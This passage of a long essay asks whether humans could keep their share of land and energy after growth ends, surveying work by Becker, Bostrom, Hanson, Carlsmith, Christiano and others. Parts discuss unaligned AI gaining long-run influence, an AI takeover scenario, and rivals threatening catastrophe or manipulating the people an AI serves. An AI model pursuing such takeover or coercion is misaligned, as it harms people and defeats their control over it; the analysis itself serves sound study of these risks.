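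The 690-year figure is based on a constant yield of 2%. *Leverage constraints and real interest rates* describes a textbook case in which the interest rate is an average of households' rates of impatience, weighted by size, and falls towards the lowest rate as the patient households get richer. If humans and digital lineages start with half the land each and spend 2.1% and 1.9% of their wealth a year, the yield starts at 2% and drifts down towards 1.9%. The humans' shortfall gradually doubles, so their share halves in about 550 years.

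Nobody has observed a real economy follow this path to its end. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano starts from a similar model, in which the share of those who do not invest keeps falling until those with extremely patient values control most resources and the distribution stops changing. He calls the model "empirically untenable" for the world so far, because the most valuable resource has been people, and an owner cannot own the next generation. But machines, land and ideas stay with their owners, so he thinks machine intelligence may bring the world much closer to the model.

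Becker's strongest assumption is that a dynasty's patience (its discount factor) stays the same for centuries, through marriages, quarrels and changes of fashion. If people instead become less patient as they get richer, several households can keep property indefinitely. On the other hand, households that lose their property in Becker's model still have wages to live on, whereas human wages after saturation may not buy enough food.

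### Why a lineage bred to copy would save

Lineages that selection has shaped to multiply can still be patient. A lineage that wants as many copies as possible over all time, and has $3,000 to spare, could run one idle copy for a year. (A working copy at subsistence already pays for itself, so it doesn't need the money.) Or it could buy land yielding 2%, which brings in $60 a year, enough to run a copy for a fiftieth of each year. After 50 years the land has paid for one year of copy-time, as much as the idle copy would have had, and after 500 years it has paid for ten. A lineage that values future copies as much as present ones would therefore buy the land.

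Selection would favour this behaviour even in lineages that never reason about it. Suppose one lineage owns only 0.01% of all land and spends 0.5% of its wealth a year, while everyone else spends 2%. If its copies keep the habit, it will own half of all land after about 610 years. Its members don't need to enjoy saving or have any view about the future for this to happen.

Human owners would not have to be this thrifty to keep their share. In a growing economy, an owner who spends all her returns falls behind those who reinvest theirs. Once growth ends, she keeps the same fraction of the land as long as she spends no more than her rent, because even the most patient lineage can't buy land she doesn't sell. Becker's result describes what impatient owners would choose, but they could choose otherwise or let a trust choose for them.

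The most patient owner might also be human. One family could then own everything, which would be dreadful for other people but would leave humanity's resource share at 100%. Humanity loses its share only if the patient buyers are digital or are funds that benefit no human. An AI-managed charitable trust that reinvests nearly all its income might be such a fund, even if no AI system owned any land.

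### Patient heirs under full automation

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought this argument to a much wider audience with *Capital in the 22nd Century* at the end of December 2025. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can do all the work, additional capital no longer needs additional workers to be useful, so this check on inequality disappears.

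Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way. The right amount of risk is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Risk matters here, though not in Blume and Easley's model, because Trammell and Patel compare people who all save the same fraction. Today, when one fortune is squandered, somebody can earn a new one by working. Under full automation, squandering would be the only limit on old fortunes, and a family that squandered its wealth could essentially never recover.

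Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. The law has not always allowed such restrictions. Fee tails, an older way to keep an estate in the family, made them even easier to impose, but most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. Humans who want their descendants to keep their share for a thousand years would need legislators to leave such arrangements alone for that long.

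Most of the essay is about a growing economy, in which only about 5% of income goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise to 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, so it matters which assets people hold when growth ends. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, but most of the value of an ordinary house comes from the building and the neighbours. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

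The essay also identifies a policy that would make a group's share of income depend on its size. Trammell and Patel write that if governments cap the ratio between the highest income and the median, the future could belong to those with the highest birthrates after all. They have human families in mind, but the effect would be much larger with agents that can be copied. With ten billion humans and 990 billion digital agents, an equal dividend for every mind would give humans 1% of the income, however much land they had owned before. A tax whose revenue was paid out per lineage, or only to humans, would not have this effect.

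In January 2026 the economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, however much capital there is. Scarce land would be enough to break that condition. He is surely right about a saturated world, where accumulation has stopped by definition. But he is arguing against the claim that workers' share of income falls to zero. Ownership of a fixed stock of land can still become more concentrated, and Becker's result requires diminishing returns.

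In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that the owners would be human. He argues that the best returns would go to AI systems told to seek them, so if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will end up with all of it. Several of the critics he quotes doubt that human property law would last. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it odd that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

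The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, for reasons given in an earlier essay. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans who own all the capital with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned almost all the capital of their time and controlled politics, but still lost their dominance. In Kulveit's summary, rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and humans can't just buy a share of everything because AI systems know more about what is worth buying. Trammell and Patel's own figures lend this some support. In the United States, the fraction of corporate capital in private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

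This is a good argument about the period before saturation. The aristocrats could keep every acre and still fall behind, because factories and railways were new wealth that they did not own. After saturation, when all reachable resources are in use and technology has stopped changing, no new kinds of capital appear, so a landowner has much less to misjudge. Zvi's argument about returns is also weaker then, because a clever investor can take nothing from an owner who neither trades nor borrows. So humans might keep a steady share after growth ends, but it would be very small if they had already lost most of it.

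### Rich rentiers and poor ones

Bostrom's book gives two quite different pictures of humans living on property. In one, capital earns all the income, and humans who own some become very wealthy. In the other, most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", and may be unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that exist in their world. In *Superintelligence 18*, the host of the reading group thought the second picture unlikely, because humans with some capital should do well unless others steal it or cleverly manoeuvre it away from them, or the human population grows enormously.

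That last condition is easy to overlook, because population growth can make humans poor without reducing their share. In the earlier model with cheap copies, ten humans divided a rent of 50, or 5 each, and food for one human cost 0.1. If their population grew to 500, each would receive 0.1, just enough for food. At 1% growth a year, this would take about 390 years. Humans would still own all the land and receive half of output. Families that kept their numbers down would stay rich, as long as the law let them keep their inheritance.

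### Does the share matter, or the amount?

A group whose share of a fixed total falls may still have plenty. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13. One billionth of the Sun's output would be nearly 20,000 times what humanity uses now. Divided among ten billion people, that is 38 megawatts each, enough for almost any private comfort people have imagined.

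Zvi would gladly accept a thousand times his current wealth, with no ageing or death, while other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and regards such inequality as a problem in itself. Zvi concedes that people have good reason to fear inequality when wealth turns into power.

Whether a person can buy something that exists only once depends on her share, because even a vast total can't supply it to everyone. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. A person with 38 megawatts would be outbid for that beach, and might also be outbid for a farm or a home on Earth if richer bidders wanted the site.

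Slow losses would also take a very long time to reduce humanity's energy supply to what it uses today. If humans began with 60% of the Sun's output and lost 0.1% of their holdings each year, they would reach that level after about 30,000 years. At 1% a year, they would reach it after about 3,000 years.

People whose goals can always use more resources can't take the same comfort. A second galaxy adds little for someone who just wants to live well, but it lets someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, or as much suffering as possible to be prevented, do about twice as much good. If the share of resources serving that goal drops from 60% to a billionth, she loses nearly everything she hoped to achieve, even if she and everyone she knows live in luxury.

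## The case that selection removes whatever does not serve reproduction

An owner who lives on her rent can spend it on a garden, a string quartet or long lunches, none of which enlarges her estate. Competitors who forgo such spending might eventually replace her. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, who are conscious and do some things simply because they enjoy them, with agents who devote everything to fitness, that is, to leaving more successors.

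Humans and digital agents can each be eudaemonic or not. An emulation that plays chess for fun is eudaemonic, and Bostrom sees no basic moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. Humanity's share could therefore shrink while enjoyable lives flourished, or humans could keep all the land while joyless machines did the work. Bostrom challenges the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far, but he doesn't predict that the joyless agents will win. Any species able to ask whether evolution will keep producing better things will have a history of success, however rare such histories are.

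### Outsourced minds and endless work

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to divide minds into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and so earn more. An emulation that rarely does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own. Later it might rent a language module, and finally an executive module that inspects its goals and runs its affairs. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking pay more for the same result and lose ground to the rest. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, and a rich, highly intelligent society could contain nobody whose welfare matters.

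This scenario depends on a guess about engineering. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module designed for it, the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts that possibility but sees no reason to count on it, because human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect with fast links. The scenario also assumes that a collection of efficient modules would not be conscious.

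In his other scenario, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, dancing and friendship were part of a way of life that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but the fittest life in future might be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against projecting our own feelings onto these workers when judging whether they would suffer.

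Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a form of advertising, as the peacock's tail did. Much display in nature attracts mates, and an agent that copies itself doesn't need one. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have little use for witty conversation as evidence of intelligence. Even display that survived might be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth.

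### Why a small cost can be fatal

How much a taste for play threatens an agent's survival depends on how the agent earns its living. Suppose a conscious digital worker runs on 10 watts, while an unconscious one does the same work on 9.9. In a Malthusian equilibrium, employers can get as many of the cheaper workers as they want, so the wage settles at the price of 9.9 watts. A conscious worker without savings is then 1% short of its upkeep and has to shut down. This selection still works after saturation.

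Owners who spend some of their returns lose their share of wealth more slowly. Suppose hobbyists and workaholics start with half of all wealth each, and capital returns 5% a year. The workaholics reinvest everything, while the hobbyists spend a fifth of their returns on pleasure, so the hobbyists' wealth grows at 4%. After 100 years the hobbyists own 27% of the total. After 500 years they own 0.7%, even though they are about 485 million times richer than when they started.

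If growth ends at that point, hobbyists who spend no more than their rent keep their 0.7%. If it had ended after the first century, they would have kept 27%.

Competition has spread at least one way of life that few people would have chosen. Assadi recounts that farming yielded more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours and tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were nonetheless more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. But farming was a new technology, and hunter-gatherers had no court to defend their claim to the land. The case is therefore good evidence about competition without secure property, but much weaker evidence about owners whom the law protects.

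### Could the hobbyists live on what they already own?

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of population and wealth keeps falling. He questions whether they could stop fitter agents from taking their property in the long run. In a footnote, he allows that if property rights were strictly enforced, they might miss out only on resources they never owned.

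Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the fitter agents would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. But after saturation, that opportunity is gone. The remaining question is whether the hobbyists can keep what they have, and Bostrom gives several reasons why a free market might not protect them.

One is robbery, which could take the form of a coup, a long series of small thefts, or laws that favour the more productive side. Hobbyists could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive.

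Another is a change in values. Suppose that in each generation of 30 years, 1% of hobbyist estates pass to heirs who care only about growth, and no estates pass the other way. After about 2,070 years, half the hobbyists' property will belong to people who care only about growth, without any theft or sale. Emulations could slow this a great deal, since they don't age and can check a copy against the original before running it. Bostrom also suggests an emulation could appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse any modification the original would not have approved.

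He doubts, though, that eudaemonic agents could prevent every unwanted change without freezing society. Even perfect copying would not be enough, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies.

The last reason is free-riding. A million people may all want playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference, so nobody pays. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fund other people's happy lives, but not for an owner who enjoys her own garden, because she gets the benefit herself.

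If property rights did collapse, Bostrom expects agents to fight in shifting alliances that include both the playful and the joyless. If agents could verifiably bind themselves to an alliance forever, the playful members of the winning one might be permanently safe. He would rather reach that safety without a war, through a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

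### Hired labour, and values that cost too much

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated three things that often go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once technology is advanced enough. But human values could still compete if AI systems worked for humans as the guard works for the parent. The landowners who live on rent while copies do the work are in much the same position as the parent.

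Getting AI systems to pursue what their owners want may be difficult and expensive. Carlsmith sets that problem aside and asks whether the owners' values might be a handicap even if the AI systems served those values perfectly. Owners who refuse to lie, who must protect fragile human bodies, or who stop to reflect before acting may lose to rivals who don't, whether or not the economy is growing.

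He then distinguishes contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races, from contests in which one side has an advantage the other can't copy. In a simple model of the difference, two civilisations, A and B, have 10 units of energy each and race for an unclaimed region worth 20. Each wins a share of the region equal to its share of all the energy burned in the race.

| | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with |
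|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to split the region | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both race for profit | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| A races for profit, B burns everything | 4.1 | 10 | 11.7 | 14.1 |

When both race for profit, each stops after burning 5 units because burning more would use up more than it gained. Both would gain from a treaty, and the only difficulty is enforcing it. In the last row, B has what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, meaning it values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. B therefore counts the 10 units it burned as a benefit. With the 14.1 it still has to consume, it gets 24.1 in all, so an equal split that gives it 20 is a bad offer.

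Carlsmith concludes that agreement can't end a contest of this kind. In the model, A could still gain a little by giving up 14.1 units of the region without a race and saving its own fuel. But it would then have 15.9, well short of 20, and B would start the next race with more than an equal split of everything would have given it. A could also copy B and burn everything, but it would have to put off whatever it wanted the energy for.

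Nobody has found an agent with fully locust-like values. When an audience member questioned how general the argument was, Carlsmith admitted that the example was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the opponent from all possible value systems. Real competition might never produce such an opponent. Another questioner expected half-locusts to appear long before complete ones. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push values in the same direction, since each step towards valuing power for its own sake could bring an advantage. He also regretted using "locust" as a label, since it is insulting, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

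### A race that burns the prize

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) contains the most detailed model of such a race. In the model, colonists send "seeds", small craft that can each start a colony, to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while on local resources and then launches seeds of its own. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against craft that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

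Let R be the resources a colony has built up, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of surviving seeds per colony is then

G = R/(CA)

Hanson shows that at the leading edge G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, must equal 1. Suppose a colony waits 50 years, launches 2,000 seeds, and one in 1,000 survives. It founds two new colonies, so its lineage doubles each generation. A rival that launches 1,000 seeds after 40 years founds only one colony, but does so ten years earlier. After enough generations, the rival's descendants hold the whole frontier. Selection for speed continues until each colony in the fastest lineage founds just one successor, and all the growth at each oasis goes into craft that are mostly destroyed on the way.

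Colonists would also put a lot of resources into making their seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, a seed twice as tough has a one-in-a-million chance, so it is worth building even if it takes up to a million times the resources.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The racers use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. They will wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they have no interest in building anything that stays behind.

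### After the frontier has closed

In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the leading edge. The model doesn't cover what they would do if there were no edge left to chase. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson replied in March 1998 that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

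Hanson went further in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where he assumes that a settled oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. Selection at the frontier only weakly penalises lineages that leave a few colonists behind, and those few can fill a whole region once the race has moved on. Since later arrivals can't dislodge them, the character of the region depends on the habits of whoever first stayed put, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". He says that local selection may eventually favour some of these settlers over others, but leaves that question to others. So under the best model of the race, we have no reason to expect that only racers' values will survive after saturation.

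The race to settle space may also involve too few generations for selection to do much. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's model has many generations because each journey is short, whereas settlers who travel very long distances in a single trip go through only a few.

Growth from expansion slows in any case. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows as the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate after t years is 3/t. That is 1% after 300 years and 0.01% after 30,000. An owner who acquired nothing more after year 300 would still see her share fall to a millionth of what it was by year 30,000.

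Once expansion stops, much depends on whether owners can defend themselves. Assadi lists three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong defensive advantage. A defender with this advantage could ignore its rivals and spend its resources as it liked.

Distance helps the defender. An invading fleet has to carry fuel to slow down, and a laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would arrive where its target had been five million years earlier. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and therefore estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this, and the physics is too uncertain for the 80% to be more than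 a guess.

Even if the commenter is right about galaxies, humans and digital agents would probably share planets and power grids. Humans could not rely on millions of years of warning if the agents running their farms and courts turned against them.

Defence also has to work against attackers who gain nothing from attacking. Hanson noted that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis using few resources, without letting anyone take what it held. The same commenter raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state. If anyone could trigger it, an agent with a tiny share of resources could destroy everything, so keeping a large share would not protect anyone.

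In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues more broadly that with enough selection, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, whatever kind of society they live in and whether or not it has a frontier. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it, and if an autocrat decides, it will favour those the autocrat prefers. This is a serious problem for humans living on rent, since the government that rations copying probably also enforces property law.

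However, the argument holds only if some types keep leaving more successors than others. If a government in a saturated world gave every lineage a fixed quota, selection would have little effect. Hanson thinks stopping evolution would take a strong civilisation-wide government, and he fears that a civilisation under one would slowly rot. He adds that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction happens to serve other values, though these might be hard to maintain.

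Ways of life also can't all be ranked on one scale from weak to strong. Carlsmith pointed out that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. Several types could then persist, as two lineages have in one of Lenski's flasks. But a group survives in this way only if it does something better than its rivals. Humans couldn't do so if they were worse than digital agents at every kind of work and their property weren't secure.

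### What pure competitors would still have

A world of competitors who care only about growth need not be empty. Carlsmith expects these locust-like agents to be extremely intelligent, because they would still have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight clever opponents. A questioner suggested that a superintelligence might instead release a simple, mindless replicator in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought the replicator would probably lose to intelligent rivals.

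If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, competitors would be conscious too. Bostrom's outsourcers lose consciousness because they split their minds into separate parts, so on this view the outcome depends on whether any part, or the network joining them, still needs a model of itself. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to settle this.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, though agents that get what they want might feel something like it. He also doubts that usefulness guarantees beauty, since missiles aren't especially beautiful. But a competitive world might be varied, with many kinds of agent constantly adapting to one another, whereas a universe full of paperclips would be the same everywhere. He compares such a world to nature today, which people already disagree about. He still thinks nobody should simply let unconstrained competition run, because it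 could plausibly be terrible.

Cooperation is more likely to survive selection than most good things because it often benefits those who cooperate. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) includes models in which cooperation and fairness evolve under diminishing returns. A loaf is worth little to someone who already has nine but a great deal to someone who has none, so two agents whose luck varies can both gain by sharing. Each therefore has a reason to help a partner who will be able to return the favour. Carlsmith worries that this incentive gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. Unlike landowners, humans with only their labour to sell might have nothing to offer in return.

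## The case that far-sighted agents of any values can keep pace

The hobbyists fell behind the workaholics because they spent a fifth of their returns on pleasure instead of reinvesting everything. A hobbyist who cared about the year 3000 as much as about this weekend could have kept up by reinvesting everything too and postponing the chess. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has generalised this into an argument that competition need not favour selfish or joyless agents.

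Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that the first agent would be foolish to start creating happy people while its rival spread unchecked. It would instead gather and defend resources, or join with others to stop the rival, and use its share to create happy people later. Until then the two agents behave alike, so selection favours neither.

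Christiano thinks selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, as in Becker's model, and he extends the point to families and politics. People who care about the future may have more children to shape it, and a faction that cares who governs in 100 years will give up victories today to influence who does. He expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care now about what happens then, and he thinks desires that concern only oneself would eventually "die off".

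### Why rabbits and charities are poor guides

Most of the creatures that have spread simply eat and breed, which seems to count against the claim that far-sighted agents of any values can keep pace. Christiano attributes this to a limitation of evolution, which never produced animals that reason back from a distant goal to the steps that lead there. A rabbit breeds because of drives that happened to leave many rabbits behind, not because it wants rabbits to occupy the meadow in a century. Christiano sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value growth for itself expand aggressively, while those with another purpose find it hard to grow as a means without compromising that purpose.

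Values also pass unreliably from one generation to the next. A founder who wants a charity to last has to hire staff, whose values slowly pull it back towards what is normal among the people available for hire. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a sixteenth-century noble who could have done little to fulfil very specific wishes for the future, while a noble who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to wait.

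Machines might remove both obstacles, since they could plan over centuries and pass on their goals intact. Assadi points out that error correction could preserve even complex values indefinitely, and that engineers could reset a system whose goals had drifted. It is still unclear how faithful the copies would be in practice. History is therefore only weak evidence against Christiano's view, though it doesn't support his view either, because nobody has yet seen far-sighted agents with faithful heirs compete.

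In a comment on the 2013 post, Wei Dai listed three premises Christiano had left unstated. People would have to build far-sighted systems with stable values soon, before much more evolution took place. They would have to give those systems the altruistic values people still held. And the systems would have to beat rivals that were short-sighted or had drifting values, or at least survive among them.

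Christiano agreed that human values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would handle this above 50% but below 90%. His only objection was that a competitor that can't reason about the future looked weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

Wei Dai answered that the value-stable systems people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive, and that many researchers preferred designs he called "heuristic soup". This worry still applies because developers train today's leading AI systems on examples and feedback, and can't write down exactly what goals those systems have.

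### Ninety-nine against one

Christiano's 2019 essay starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1%. We might hope that 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. That hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, under which a group of humans can match any strategy a similarly sized AI could use to gain long-run influence. The humans need flexible influence, such as land, energy and money, because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

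The assumption supplies what is missing from a theorem by Jessica Taylor. In Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, n players each choose an action, and the rules give player i a share s_i of some prize. No share is negative, and

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

The shares may also depend on an unknown fact. The game is symmetric, meaning that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the other side chooses.

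To prove this, suppose 99 humans face one AI that chooses its action by some method, which may involve chance. Each human can use the same method, randomizing independently and without coordinating with the others. Nothing in the rules then favours the AI over any human, so each of the 100 players has an expected share of 1%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

A smaller majority gets a weaker guarantee. Suppose five players have $2 each and pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more common colour pays $1 to everyone who picked the other. Two players form a team, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The best the remaining three can do is split two and one, which leaves them with $5 of the $10, down from $6. The theorem guarantees exactly that half to a coalition with 60% of the players.

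The theorem gives a minority no useful guarantee. In Taylor's example, everyone picks a number, and only those who chose the most popular one share the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority can secretly agree on one drawn at random, which leaves each outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. Minorities do much better in many other contests. But if humans had already lost most of their resources by the time growth ended, the theorem would not guarantee them any minimum share.

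Real competitors also have different circumstances, so the best plan for the owner of a dam may be useless to the owner of a desert. Taylor suggests that the majority copies a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, but admits that it isn't obvious how to infer this method from a rival's actions. Christiano answers that humans would use whatever procedure the rival used to find its plan, so they wouldn't have to watch the rival and imitate it.

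### Agents that copy on someone else's behalf

If the assumption holds, humans can keep their share of resources without copying themselves. Suppose a family of five owns 1% of all land, and a digital lineage that likes having copies owns another 1%. The family's AI systems make as many copies of themselves as the lineage does, earn as much, and spend as much on guards and lawyers. Both estates can stay at 1% for centuries. The family's share of the population is close to zero, but it keeps its share of resources as long as its agents stay loyal and it stays in charge of them.

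Staying in charge of their AI systems may put people at a disadvantage. Wei Dai sees a basic tension between an AI system respecting its user's day-to-day wishes and being able to compete over the long run. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is gaining the better position but be unable to stop it without letting an AI of their own choose every move.

Christiano replied that the user need not approve each move. He had in mind an instruction closer to "make me money" while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as fixing a particular bug, and that he seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that such AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. The family in the example needs to give a broad instruction, so it also needs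 agents it can trust with one.

People could also lose their share by choosing a bad agent. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Such a transfer could be lawful and voluntary, and they would not recover the property however well they copied strategies afterward.

His essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he concludes that it isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the essay, traced most of the failures to three causes: some goals make influence easier to gather, real contests don't have a constant sum, and people want other things besides long-run influence.

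Goals that are easy to check have an advantage because it is easier to build an AI system or an institution that pursues them. A company can measure its profits every quarter, but a family that wants its grandchildren to live well has no comparable figure. Simple goals also make alliances easier. Two AI systems that both pursue the goal of making paperclips can merge and lose nothing, while two families would have to settle who decides what. Some goals could also be easier to persuade people to adopt. Carlsmith's locust-like agents have a related advantage because they value burning resources, which everyone else counts as a loss.

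### Threats and free riders

Once resources are saturated, the world more closely resembles Taylor's game, because the total can no longer grow and one side can gain only if another loses. But the total can still fall if somebody destroys part of it.

Christiano describes a group with 1% of resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99% can't copy this strategy because they don't want the world destroyed. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is.

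Wei Dai constructed a small game in which the same thing happens between equals. Only one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and both losing at 0. B also values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2 because it would much rather one of them survived than neither. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of victory and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, except that B's button gives B the 60% chance of victory. If B passes too, a fair coin picks the winner.

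We can solve this backwards. B would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the coin is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A gives up more than B by pressing the same button. If B moved first, B would press at once and A would still never win.

Taylor's proof requires the total a player cares about to be constant, and here it is not. How much this weakens the case for human owners depends on whether anyone can credibly threaten ruin after saturation. If defence is easy and nobody has a weapon that could destroy everything, the contest is close to constant-sum and the game matters little.

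Small groups can also gain by letting larger ones pay for common protection. Suppose a group with 99% of the resources pays to guard against disasters that would hit everyone, while the remaining 1% contribute nothing and use the money they save to buy land from the majority. If the majority's holdings therefore grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the minority's, its share falls to half after about 4,600 years. A tax on everyone would prevent this, and the majority should be able to impose one. Christiano makes the broader point that a large majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy when it can stop the minority from using it.

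### What living people cost

Digital agents that work for humans have to keep those humans alive, while their rivals may have no one to support. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that even AI systems that had seized all power could keep physical humans alive using well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. The main drawback for the systems would be delay, but sparing humans would probably slow their industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth of those resources.

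A delay that makes almost no difference to the world as a whole can still ruin one competitor. If two equal sides each double in size every month, as Hanson's emulation economy does, and one waits a month for the sake of its humans, that side ends up with a third of the total. If it waits a year, it ends up with about 0.02%. For this reason, Redwood Research makes an exception for an industrial race among AI systems that can't coordinate. So living humans set their own side back most before saturation.

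After growth ends, the human side's only remaining disadvantage is the expense of supporting living people. If the law protects property, humans can pay for this out of their rent and lose no land. The expense becomes a handicap if the two sides keep contesting property, in court or by force, and each gains in proportion to what it spends on the contest. Suppose a year's income is 2% of wealth, the human side spends a fraction c of its income on living people, and both sides spend everything else on the contest. The human side's growth rate is then 0.02c below its rivals', and its share of property falls from 99% to 50% in ln 99/(0.02c) years.

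| Fraction of income spent on living people | Yearly handicap | Years to fall from 99% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.000000002% | 230 billion |
| 1% | 0.02% | 23,000 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2,300 |
| 50% | 1% | 460 |

A billionth of the Sun's output would be enough for ten billion people to live in luxury, so humans who controlled most of a solar system would use a negligible share of their resources to live that way. The lower rows are closer to a saturated Earth, or to a world where people's standard for a decent life rises with the economy.

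The table assumes that people cut their spending as their side's income falls. If the bill is instead a fixed amount that starts at 10% of income, the decline speeds up, because each loss leaves less income to pay the bill. Holdings then fall to half after about 2,000 years, and some 300 years later the bill equals the human side's entire income.

Humans are also easy to kill, which an estimate of their upkeep leaves out. As Christiano notes, a rival that needs no crops or clean air could threaten to release a plague. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure, so it isn't certain which side would have more to fear. In the extreme case, he thinks AI systems could put humans into storage and revive them when the danger had passed, though he admits that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it. A rival can also redirect an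 AI that serves a person by manipulating what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but many would find that worse than storage.

### Far-sighted fanatics and cautious heirs

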